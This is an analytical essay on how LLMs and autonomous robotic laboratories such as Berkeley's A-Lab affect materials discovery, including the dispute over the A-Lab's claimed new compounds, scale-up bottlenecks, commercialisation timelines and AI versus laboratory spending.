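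Newer models do respond to results, but not well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets from chemistry and biology. The LLMs overreacted to new data. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, yet they kept choosing candidates close to those already tried. Chemical knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments on average, though the margin of error included zero. The LLMs beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no setup reliably beat the statistical baseline overall.

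Demir and colleagues tested five openly available LLMs on materials data. This table gives the average number of experiments each method needed to find the best material:

| Search | Candidates | Random choice | Bayesian optimisation | Five LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rotation in Fe–Co–Ni films | 921 | 462 | 8 | 23–111 |
| Resistance to demagnetising, same films | 921 | 448 | 92 | 195–290 |
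| Strength of steels | 312 | 159 | 43 | 44–88 |
| Electrostrain (stretching in an electric field) of ceramics | 81 | 40 | 18 | 14–28 |

Every LLM beat random choice. Some also beat Bayesian optimisation, but only on the smallest search. Irrelevant details also affected the LLMs' choices. On the steels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never chose a candidate beyond the first 100 in the list, although the order was random.

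*What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* is the most direct test on inorganic powders. Given two recipes for the same oxide, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the one that gave the purer product 72% of the time. Hiding the target and the ingredients lowered its accuracy only to 68%, while hiding the temperatures lowered it by about 14 percentage points. The LLM had mostly learned to favor the hotter recipe.

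The researchers then replayed the 240 syntheses as a search that tried three recipes per round. The LLM's first ranking was useful, while the Gaussian process, which had no data yet, did worse than chance. By the second round the two did equally well. A simple rule that tried the hottest recipes first found good ones sooner than the LLM. But the rule did much worse than chance on an oxide that formed only at low temperatures, where the LLM still did better than chance. Showing the LLM the results of earlier rounds improved its ranking slightly.

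These studies support using an LLM to choose the first experiments and a statistical model to choose the later ones. Gupta et al. and Akke et al. both recommend separating the two jobs. *La Agente Óptima* cites an earlier study in which such combinations beat Bayesian optimisation alone, especially when the LLM's hypotheses guided the early experiments. In some of its tests, though, an LLM alone did as well or better.

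### What fewer experiments are worth

The number of materials a laboratory can develop recipes for in a year is the number of runs it does divided by the runs each material needs, so halving the runs per material has the same effect as doubling capacity. The illustrative CVD laboratory develops five materials a year at 100 runs each. It would develop ten if each took 50 runs, or if it spent another $200,000 a year on a second reactor with its own technician.

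A method's speed should be compared with what the laboratory would otherwise do, because a method six times as fast as random choice does not multiply a skilled chemist's output by six. If it were 1.3 times as fast as the chemist, the laboratory would develop 6.5 materials a year instead of five. If an LLM's head start saves six runs, about two rounds in the powder study, output rises by 6% when a material takes 100 runs and by 25% when it takes 30.

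Needing fewer experiments can also be better than having more equipment. A second reactor lets a lab study twice as many materials but doubles the number of samples to measure and interpret. Halving the experiments needed for each material lets the lab study just as many without adding samples. It also shortens the wait when each round of experiments depends on the last. In the battery example, cutting ten rounds of lifetime tests to five would save more than a year.

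These savings apply only when the search includes a good recipe. In the powder study, two of the eight oxides reached at most 41% and 27% purity across the 30 conditions. A perfect optimiser would have reached those figures sooner, but a purer sample would probably have needed different ingredients or another method.

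## Laboratories run by robots and AI

Choosing experiments well means each material needs fewer of them. Robots can also help a laboratory run more experiments, since they can weigh, mix and heat samples all night. In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out the experiments, and software interprets the results and picks the next ones.

The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists argued that none of the compounds was new, and in January 2026 the developers corrected the paper.

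### How the A-Lab worked

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose its targets. They began with compounds that the Materials Project labelled "theoretical" and placed on the hull or within 10 meV/atom of it. They dropped compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. Calculations suggested that 146 of the remaining 432 candidates would survive heating in air, and the team picked from these the ones whose raw materials were easy to obtain.

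Specialised language models, much smaller than today's LLMs, proposed the first recipes. One model looked for known materials similar to the target and copied their ingredients, much as a chemist would reason by analogy. Another model predicted the temperature. Each target got up to five recipes, and the team averaged their temperatures so that all five could share a furnace.

A machine weighed the powders into a vial, and a centrifuge mixed them with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls. A pipette moved the slurry into a crucible to dry. A robotic arm then loaded up to eight crucibles into one of four furnaces, which held them at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the crucibles cooled, another machine ground the product, and an arm placed the powder in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes.

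A neural network compared each diffraction pattern with those of known and predicted crystals, and other software checked the result by Rietveld refinement. If the target made up less than half of the sample, a program called ARROWS³ chose the next recipe. It modelled reactions as occurring between two solids at a time, and avoided routes in which an early product uses up most of the available energy. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, formed iron phosphate and calcium phosphate, which release only 8 meV/atom when they react to form the target. The program found a route through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ that left 77 meV/atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

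The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their targets. By the corrected count, it made 36 of 57 compounds, 30 with the first recipes and six only after ARROWS³ proposed new ones. Four results were inconclusive. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 had reactions that were too slow, one lost an ingredient to evaporation, one formed a glass, and one was unstable. Errors in the calculated energies probably explain the other three.

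### The case against the new compounds

The strongest criticism came from chemists at Princeton University and University College London. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed 43 compounds: the original 41, and two more that the Berkeley team had made by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand. Seven of the 43 made up less than half of their samples. The critics found these faults in the other 36, some of which had more than one:

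| Fault | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The fit to the XRD pattern is too poor to mean anything | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these faults. The critics had to read the data off the published graphs, which lowered its quality, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. Several cases are still clear. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra peak near 21.1° that the measured pattern lacks. The size of the repeating cell also fits a random mixture of the two metals. It is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample, which is about a quarter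 of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected if one metal atom in four is nickel. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

Five other compounds were ordered versions of lead–antimony oxides that chemists had described in disordered form in the 1980s. In the disordered form of one of them, tin and antimony share positions. These elements have 50 and 51 electrons, so by the estimate used earlier for terbium and samarium, the peaks that would reveal their ordering are about 10,000 times weaker than the main ones. An XRD scan could not show whether the A-Lab had made the predicted compound or the known one, and the critics argue that in such cases the known material is the better explanation.

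Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, had replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 to early criticism. According to Chemistry World, he wrote that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also gave evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. That evidence could not settle the main objection, because an ordered compound and its disordered version contain the same elements in the same proportions.

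### What the correction settled

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that they refitted the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. They write that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic materials".

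In its correction, the A-Lab team concedes most of the argument about novelty. The two sides still define success differently. The A-Lab team includes partly disordered versions of the targets among its 36 successes, while Di Gianluca and colleagues count a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before.

Their work also shows how easily known compounds can be mistaken for new ones. They had mainly used database labels to screen out reported compounds, and a more thorough literature search later found earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". The A-Lab's developers had relied on the same label, and their corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of its targets.

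The argument over what the 17 days of experiments had produced lasted more than two years. Pires and colleagues contrast this kind of research with mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. Materials science has no equivalent check, and testing a claimed synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

The A-Lab's developers have since changed how they identify products. Dairaghi reports that their newer XRD software passes ambiguous results to a human expert. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that weighs several possible identifications of the same pattern without having to settle on one.

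### A second A-Lab, with language models

The first A-Lab worked in open air, which ruled out many battery materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, a sealed cabinet that people reach into through built-in gloves. Between 3 November and 26 December 2025, the new lab made 352 samples of lithium chlorides that contain one or more other metals, in search of solid electrolytes. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and LLM agents running GPT-5 designed the other 263.

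One agent looked for odd results, suggested a cause and designed an experiment to test it. Another looked for patterns across all the samples and applied them to new compositions. Late in the campaign, Bayesian optimisation gave the second agent a list of 40 promising candidates to choose from.

The first agent's best find began with a poorly conducting compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine. The agent detected signs of unreacted ingredients in the sample and raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C. With a slight change in composition as well, the conductivity rose from 0.046 to 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre, the highest that Fei and colleagues highlight. A chemist might well have tried the same thing, but the agent didn't need anyone to inspect the sample first.

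Fei and colleagues report that the success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 LLM-designed samples (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). They counted a sample as a success if it was nearly pure, had the intended structure and had a conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre. If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. None of the initial human-designed samples succeeded, but people had chosen those partly to test the equipment. The experiment cannot show how much the LLM contributed because it had no parallel campaign run by Bayesian optimisation alone or by a chemist.

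The agents were also limited by what the laboratory could measure. They often attributed differences in conductivity to how the metals were ordered in the crystal, but the glovebox system had no instrument to test this.

### Other laboratories

| Laboratory | What it makes | Output | Samples a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (2023) | Oxide and phosphate powders, heated in air | 353 in 17 days | 21 |
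| Glovebox A-Lab (2025) | Lithium chloride powders, under nitrogen | 352 in 53 days | 7 |
| Radical AI (2026) | Alloys | Company figure | More than 25 |
| Carbon Copilot | Carbon nanotubes, by CVD | Over 500 results in 43 days | 12 |

Radical AI is a New York company founded in 2024, with Ceder as its chief science officer. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* that the company's robots make every alloy sample without help. Electron microscopy, XRD and oxidation tests also run automatically, but the tests that pull a sample until it breaks still need people. Scientists also guide the analysis and label the data. An alloy can show promise in these tests before anyone knows whether a factory could produce it, and the company has not yet started on manufacturing.

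Rock-Torcivia names Lila Sciences and Neon's developer, Periodic Labs, as competitors building similar laboratories, but gives a daily output only for Radical AI.

CRESt, a system from MIT that appeared in *Nature* in 2025, searches for catalysts made of many elements. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) reports that CRESt explored mixtures of eight elements and found a catalyst with 9.3 times the performance per unit of cost. That gain could come from better performance, lower cost or both. CRESt also uses models that interpret images and text, so it can draw on published papers and microscope images, and monitor experiments for problems through cameras.

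The University of Nottingham announced a laboratory for heat-resistant coatings in November 2026. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes two robotic arms that prepare a solution, move it to a furnace and collect the product after it cools. Software then uses the results to choose new compositions. The researchers have used the laboratory to prepare candidates with the pyrochlore structure, the same family as the A-Lab's lead–antimony oxides. Attwood does not report the laboratory's daily output or any confirmation by other groups. The work so far mainly shows that one automated sequence can combine liquid handling with a hot furnace, which the team considers a key difficulty.

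### What robots do badly

Powders are harder to handle automatically than liquids because they differ in density, grain size, hardness and how easily they flow. The A-Lab turned its powders into a slurry partly for this reason. The lab could not regrind a sample and heat it again, which chemists routinely do to finish slow reactions. When the team did this by hand, two more targets formed. Powders can also stick to their crucibles, as a third of Prein and colleagues' samples did, and a robot arm designed for loose powder cannot easily handle them.

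Air-sensitive samples need a glovebox, which makes repairs harder. Fei and colleagues could not open theirs during normal operation, so they put the equipment that needs most attention near the gloves and the reliable parts, such as the furnaces, in the middle. People still sealed each XRD sample under plastic film, carried it to a diffractometer outside the glovebox, and loaded the cells for the conductivity tests. The team says full automation was possible, but they decided against it because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

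This kind of laboratory cannot provide most other conditions. The A-Lab heated its samples in air at ordinary pressure, so it could not have made LaNiO₃, which needs more oxygen, or the PNNL electrolyte, which chemists sealed in an evacuated quartz tube. Vacuum equipment for thin films can grow samples automatically, but people may still have to carry the films to an instrument, as in the gallium oxide system.

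Breakdowns are frequent enough that someone has to be on call. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spill or an empty bottle of powder can stop the A-Lab at night. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault remotely. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. If that means 3.9% of samples, a laboratory making 21 samples a day would have a problem about every 29 hours.

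LLMs do not remove these mechanical problems. AutoLabs turns a scientist's plain-language request into instructions for a chemistry robot. It loaded correct instructions for four of its five test experiments, but R&D World reports that the robot could fully carry out only two. Cameras like CRESt's may help with faults that software can detect and correct, such as a misplaced vial, but not with a broken gripper.

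All this affects which materials the laboratories study. A column in Chemistry World compares the problem to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. The A-Lab, for example, studied only compounds that are stable in air, which ruled out sulphides, and it also excluded a longer list of elements.

### Where the queue moves

Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023), published before the *Nature* campaign, said the A-Lab tested 100–200 samples a day with eight furnaces. The campaign used four furnaces and averaged 21 samples a day. At eight minutes a scan, the diffractometer could have measured 180 samples a day, so it did not limit the rate. Each furnace load took more than two hours to warm to 300 °C, because faster heating could drive off the phosphates, and at least four and a half more hours before it started to cool. If a full cycle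 took 12 hours, four furnaces with eight samples each could have processed 64 samples a day. The laboratory reached a third of that, probably because five recipes for one target left three of a furnace's eight places empty and because ARROWS³ needed the result of one experiment to plan the next.

In the glovebox A-Lab, the robots spent an average of 19 minutes weighing out each sample, 20 minutes mixing it, and 37 minutes grinding it and preparing it for XRD. Heating took 21 hours. Two furnaces with six samples each could therefore process about 14 samples a day, twice as many as the campaign averaged. Two more furnaces would raise that limit to 27. But the robots' steps add up to 76 minutes a sample, so if they handled one sample at a time, they could manage only 19 a day and would become the bottleneck. If the stations worked in parallel, the grinding step would limit the robots to 39 a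 day, and the people who seal the XRD samples and load the test cells would need to keep up.

Laboratories can also automate measurement in bulk. *NIMO* (2026) describes a Japanese system that mixes battery electrolytes and tests up to 96 cells at once. This works well for quick tests, but with the 83-day lifetime test described earlier, 96 cells would produce only about one result a day.

After that, the data must wait for people to interpret them. If a specialist needs two hours for a difficult XRD pattern, as in the earlier example, the A-Lab's 353 patterns, which the robots produced in two and a half weeks, would take nearly 18 weeks to check. The automatic refinement was supposed to avoid this delay, but its errors are a large part of why the paper needed correcting.

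Building the laboratory takes time too. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for better catalysts took about two years to set up, according to ChemistryViews. It improved the catalyst's performance sixfold, in a search that its developers thought might take a person months. Such a robot saves time overall only if it is then used for many projects, and the Liverpool team expected to transfer its methods to new problems much faster.

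### More samples, few new materials

The gain in speed depends on what the robots replace. Sisson reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't give the basis for the comparison. The A-Lab made 2.6 times as many samples a day as Prein and colleagues and kept up the pace for 17 days, which a small team would find exhausting. A chemist working on one difficult compound is much slower. Ceder told Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that finding a route can take two weeks, and that a search can last six months and still fail. But the A-Lab tried an average of six recipes per target before it succeeded or ran out of options, so its speed partly reflects how soon it abandoned unsuccessful targets.

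The saving in labour is easier to believe, although neither Berkeley campaign measured it. In the glovebox, the robots spent about 446 hours weighing, mixing and grinding, or 11 working weeks. A person would have done some of those steps faster, but would have had to work through heavy gloves.

New materials are much rarer. Leeman and colleagues credit the first A-Lab with none. Di Gianluca and colleagues, who worked without robots, made three new compounds from 34 targets: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. All three have ordered structures that are on the hull in at least one database. They also found the first known structure of a fourth compound, YCoSi₃. They point out that Gautier and colleagues had earlier made 15 new compounds from 16 targets by similar methods. Gautier's group chose its targets from a single chemical family that chemists understand well and did its own calculations for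 the competing compounds. Another group, working on sulphides and selenides, made none from 15 targets.

These studies cover different chemistries, so they do not compare robots with people directly, but they suggest that the choice of target matters more than the speed of the laboratory. Gautier and colleagues had a success rate more than ten times that of Di Gianluca and colleagues, while the gain in samples a day was only 2.6-fold.

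Bassen and colleagues judge that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. One laboratory could hardly have done so. Even if all 36 of the A-Lab's compounds had been new and it had kept up that pace, it would have added about 770 compounds a year, or about 6% of the roughly 12,600 experimental entries the ICSD gains annually.

The laboratories' failures, which published recipes leave out, may prove more useful than their compounds. About 250 of the A-Lab's 353 recipes did not produce their targets, and the system recorded what formed instead, always with the same equipment and under known conditions. From these records it built a list of 88 reactions between pairs of solids. The software could then predict that some untried recipes would fail in the same way, which cut the number left to test by up to 80%.

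## From a working sample to a product

A sample that works in the laboratory is usually a few milligrams or grams of powder, or a film the size of a fingernail. To sell the material, a company has to make far more of it at a price customers will pay, and convince them that it will last. A growing number of researchers and companies argue that this stage is now the bottleneck, rather than finding new materials.

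### From grams to tonnes

Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024) puts a laboratory's output at under a gram a day and a factory's at over a tonne, a millionfold difference. A pilot plant, a small trial version of the factory, comes between the two and might make 100 kilograms per batch. Recipes often change as production grows. For example, heat takes about a hundred times as long to reach the middle of a powder bed that is ten times as thick, so the middle may spend hours at temperatures where an unwanted compound forms.

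Some faults show up only in large batches. Certain battery materials produce toxic by-products at parts-per-million levels. One part per million of a one-gram batch is a microgram, which a chemist would probably miss, but a factory making a tonne a day would produce a gram of the by-product daily.

A laboratory can also report its best sample, while a factory needs nearly all of its output to work. Suppose a solar module contains 60 cells and a single bad cell is enough to ruin it. If 99% of the cells are good and the manufacturer can't spot the bad ones before assembly, only 55% of the modules will work, compared with 94% if 99.9% of the cells are good.

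Equipment and raw materials can also keep a material from becoming a product. Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Born-Qualified*, point out that the machine that made the sample often has no industrial equivalent. A synthesis route that is affordable for milligrams can be too expensive for tonnes, or can use up a large share of the world's supply of an element.

Most materials also have to work alongside others. Norman (2024) reports in *The hope and hype of commercial perovskites* that early perovskite solar absorbers had trouble at 100 °C, which limited how manufacturers could seal them against air and moisture. The solar company Oxford PV had to both find sealing materials that work at around 150 °C and make the perovskite stable enough to survive sealing.

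The material then goes through safety and qualification tests, which measure how it fails, whether it burns, and how heat and pressure change it. Start-ups often run out of money at this point. Customers also run their own tests. McKinsey's *The path to improved returns in materials commercialization* describes test programmes at carmakers that can last many years, and calls them rational because a part that fails exposes the carmaker to warranty claims and safety problems. People who stand to lose from a new material can also delay its approval. PVC pipe went on sale in North America in about 1952, but plumbers and pipe distributors resisted it because it simplified the plumbers' work and earned the distributors less. The resulting delays in approval lasted until 1968.

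### Who estimates the time and cost

In the Fortune article *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, Joseph Krause (2026) describes a decade between the first idea and the factory floor. Krause, who runs Radical AI, the company with the robotic alloy laboratory, takes the figure from IBM. But IBM Research's *Accelerating discovery for societal and economic impact* gives ten years and $10–100 million as the average for discovering one material with specific properties. It doesn't mention a factory or give a method or source. If IBM's figure is right, reaching the factory would take more than a decade. Krause attributes the delay to trial and error, too many papers to read, and instruments that people must run by hand. These are all research problems, which his company's product addresses.

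Other estimates come from *CuspAI* by Coyne (2026), an investor whose firm co-led a funding round for the AI materials company of that name, and from an article in The Assay on electric-car batteries. The most careful figures come from academics. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measured how long 13 technologies took to go from the first laboratory test to widespread use, defined as 20% of the highest number ever in use.

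| Source | Time | What it covers | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Research | About 10 years | Discovery of one material | Promotes its own AI tools |
| Krause | 10 years | First idea to factory floor | Runs a company built on autonomous laboratories |
| Coyne | Over 10 years | Discovery | Investor in an AI materials company |
| The Assay | 10–20 years | Discovery to wide use of a battery material | Argues that established batteries will keep their lead |
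| McKinsey | Up to 20 years | Launch to substantial revenue | Sells advice on launches |
| Works in Progress | 40–50 years | Laboratory to high-impact use | Argues for more money for scale-up |
| Gross and colleagues | Median 32 years, range 20–69 | First laboratory test to widespread use | Academic study of energy policy |

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from where each one starts and stops. Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years from invention to first sale, the same as the older average that Gerbrand Ceder quoted. But their sample includes cars and cash cards, so it is only a rough guide to materials. It also includes only successes, whereas most promising leads never become products, as Ball (2015) notes in *From academic discovery to industrial applications*.

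The cost figure is much less reliable than the time figures, because it is based on a range that IBM doesn't explain. It also can't include the cost of a large factory, since Works in Progress reports that Tesla's battery Gigafactory is rumoured to have cost at least a billion dollars.

### A slow case and a quick one

Perovskite solar cells absorb light with crystals that share the structure of the mineral perovskite. Researchers in Japan reported the first in 2009, with an efficiency of about 3%, and by 2024 the best laboratory cells had reached the low 30s. Norman reports that early cells visibly degraded after roughly an hour.

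Oxford PV began work in 2014 on tandem modules, which put a perovskite layer on top of a silicon cell to capture more of the spectrum. It shipped its first commercial modules in September 2024, 15 years after the first perovskite cell, according to pv magazine USA's *Oxford PV starts commercial distribution of perovskite solar modules* (2024). In pv magazine's *Oxford PV targets 20-year lifetime for perovskite-silicon tandem modules by 2028* (2026), the chief executive said the company was targeting a 15-year lifetime in 2026, and a 20-year lifetime and mass production in 2027. Silicon modules last 25 to 30 years.

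Other companies reached similar milestones in 2026. In July, Qcells obtained the first UL and IEC certifications, the standard safety and performance approvals, for a perovskite–silicon tandem (Norman, 2026, *Qcells secures ‘first’ UL, IEC certifications for perovskite tandem tech*). In September, Caelux signed a five-year agreement with the Indian manufacturer GREW to commercialise 4 gigawatts of tandem modules (Ojha, 2026, *Caelux signs 4GW hybrid-tandem module deal with India’s GREW*).

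Making larger devices without losing efficiency remains difficult. UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales reached 23.5% efficiency on a perovskite module 30 centimetres square, but 19.6% on one of 2.81 square metres, according to Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026). The larger module had 31 times the area and was a sixth less efficient. Spurgeon and colleagues compared solar cells, batteries and power electronics and found that technologies with a bigger gap between laboratory and commercial performance tend to have a smaller market share. Cadmium telluride cells, for example, are far from their theoretical limit, but the modules perform about as well as the cells and sell despite competition from silicon. Market share could also partly explain the size of the gap, since companies with large sales can afford to close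 it.

The liquid-crystal television was the quickest of the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues dated. Counting from its invention in 1988, it took five years to reach the shops and 20 to reach widespread use. It replaced a product that households already bought. Manufacturers had also been putting liquid crystals in watches and calculators since the 1970s, so these times exclude much of the work on the material.

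The starting date matters just as much for lithium cobalt oxide, the cathode of the first commercial lithium-ion batteries. Gross and colleagues date the battery's invention to 1979, 12 years before Sony put it on sale in 1991. But chemists first made the compound in the 1950s, according to UC Santa Barbara. Nobody showed that it would make a good cathode for more than twenty years, so the longest delay came before anyone had a battery to scale up.

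### Scale-up or discovery

"Materials innovation has a scale-up problem, not a discovery problem," according to *Charting the Path from Atom to Scale*, published in July 2026 by the Boston start-up Atomscale. Its main example is the transistor. By the 2000s the insulating layer in Intel's transistors was a few atoms thick and leaked current. Intel knew years in advance that it needed a different insulator and chose one based on hafnium, but it took more than a decade to learn to deposit it reliably and adapt the neighbouring materials. The first chips with the new insulator shipped in 2007. Hafnium supply has since become a concern, and Krause says the price has risen nearly tenfold in four years.

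Atomscale sells software for interpreting data from film growth, so it benefits if customers accept the argument. People without such a product have said much the same. Science|Business' *AI has been touted as a way of speeding up materials discovery* reports that Ben Reinhardt, the founder of Speculative Technologies, told a conference that "discovery is not the bottleneck". Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Materials Science* (2026) calls for new ways of funding the move from innovation to implementation.

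Spurgeon and colleagues write that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. Both claims need some caution. Acceleration factors that high mostly come from comparisons with random search. And if a product takes about 18 years to reach the market, a material found with the methods of 2020 would not be due until the late 2030s, so it may be too early to see whether that time has fallen.

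Some products stall after scale-up. About 115 of the 640 energy technologies that the International Energy Agency tracks are on sale but not widely adopted, according to its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Almost 80 of these had been available for more than five years. The agency mostly blames weak demand and regulation. A better recipe or a bigger reactor would not fix these problems, although a cheaper material might help.

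The main reply to the scale-up argument is that many materials remain in the laboratory because they have a serious flaw that nobody tested for. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, an online essay, explains that such flaws are easy to miss because a material has a great many properties, which vary with sample size and with conditions such as temperature and stress.

Lithium–sulphur materials lose much of their theoretical advantage in a complete battery. Sulphur can in theory store 1,675 milliampere-hours per gram, which Spurgeon and colleagues put at five to ten times the capacity of lithium-ion materials, but the gain is about twofold once the other parts of a real battery are included. Researchers concentrated on capacity in coin cells over 50 to 200 cycles and paid less attention to dissolved sulphur compounds moving between the electrodes, which drain capacity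 faster after about 100 cycles. Carbon nanotubes are very strong, but they are similarly hard to turn into products because making them longer than a few centimetres is difficult.

If the reply is right, better choices early would save time later. Suppose one candidate in ten survives a pilot-plant trial, and each trial takes two years and costs $5 million. A company with one pilot plant would need ten trials on average, or 20 years and $50 million, for each success. If a $100,000 laboratory test caught half of the bad candidates and never rejected a good one, the company would need 5.5 trials on average, or 11 years and $28.5 million including the tests. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap test of durability can be worth more than a faster way of making samples.

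Spurgeon and colleagues want researchers to build cost, durability and manufacturing limits into the search from the beginning. In their hypothetical example, a semiconductor that is ten times better on the usual measure needs another five years of development after discovery and may never sell. One that is only three times better but suits existing factories reaches packaged prototypes in 18 months. They expect trials of the approach on specific manufacturing processes to take two to three years.

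A strict early filter would also reject some materials that later prove useful. Perovskite solar cells that lasted an hour would have failed any durability test in 2009, and chemists needed years to show that they could fix the fault. Uses are hard to predict as well. Manufacturers first sold carbon fibre as home insulation, and decades later it became the main material of the Boeing 787 airliner. Early tests work best for flaws that researchers already know they cannot fix, such as dependence on a very scarce element.

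### What AI can shorten

Measured savings from AI at this stage are hard to find. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Scalable Materials Synthesis and Manufacturing*, calls the move from laboratory to factory the primary bottleneck and describes AI methods for it, such as Bayesian optimisation to find workable process settings and reinforcement learning to control a process as it runs. Most of the figures companies publish measure something else. Atomscale claims a 43-fold improvement in how well its software encodes information from a growth run it has not seen before. IBM Research reports using simulation to cut the validation of each candidate polymer from months to several days, but this step comes before any scale-up. A widely quoted 2024 claim that AI increased one company's discoveries and products came from a paper that MIT later disowned.

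The methods could still save a good deal in the pilot plant, where each run costs more than in the laboratory. If a batch takes a week and costs $20,000, finding the right settings in 20 batches instead of 40 would save 20 weeks and $400,000. LLMs could also help engineers search old batch records for the cause of a fault. Neither would do much to shorten factory construction or a cautious customer's testing.

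Ageing tests have a physical minimum duration, and as with battery lifetime tests, testing more cells at once does not shorten it. A project for the California Energy Commission (2023) ran perovskite cells for over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and left others outdoors for three months.

Engineers shorten the wait by heating the samples, because chemical damage speeds up with temperature according to the same Arrhenius formula as growth in a CVD reactor. If a module runs at 45 °C in use and 85 °C in the test, and the activation energy is 0.6 eV, damage is about 11.5 times as fast in the test, so 20 years of wear takes 21 months. If the engineers assume 0.8 eV, they will think nine months is enough. But if the true value is 0.4 eV, those nine months represent only about four years of use. Heat can also cause damage that would never happen outdoors, and a test that uses only heat misses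 damage from moisture and daily changes in temperature.

Better models could reduce this uncertainty. Orooji, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling and predicting real-world lifetime of perovskite–silicon tandem solar cells*, combine simulations of a module's energy output with its degradation rates. AI might estimate those rates from shorter tests, much as a battery's lifetime can be predicted from its first 100 cycles. For a new material, someone would still have to age real samples long enough to check the prediction.

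## What is spent on AI and what on laboratory equipment

Far more money now goes into computing than into pilot plants, furnaces and battery testers. Five American technology companies could invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. That is almost 1,800 times the $466 million that the US Department of Energy had for materials research in the same year. The ratio is weak evidence that too much money goes to computing and too little to laboratories, because most of the computing has nothing to do with materials and neither figure includes industrial laboratories.

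### The budgets

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the companies' own plans for the year. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's owner) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, leaves out SpaceX and puts the other four at $720–740 billion. These totals cover all capital spending. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business.

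The US Department of Energy, which owns national laboratories such as Berkeley, Argonne and SLAC, funds materials research through a programme called Basic Energy Sciences. Congress gave the programme $2.53 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, according to the department's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. More than half, $1.41 billion, was for 12 user facilities, where visiting researchers apply for time on large instruments. Five are X-ray light sources, two are neutron sources and five are centres for nanoscience. Materials sciences and engineering received $466 million, including $79 million for the discovery, design and synthesis of new materials.

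The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports materials research at universities, mainly through a directorate that also covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy. The White House (2026) estimated that this directorate would commit $1.32 billion in 2026. NSF requests $176 million for advanced materials and manufacturing and $655 million for AI in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

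| Spending | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing and AI** | | | |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 (plans) | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| The same four and SpaceX | 2026 (plans) | Up to $828 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Department of Energy, advanced computing research | Fiscal 2026 | $1.12 billion | Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* |
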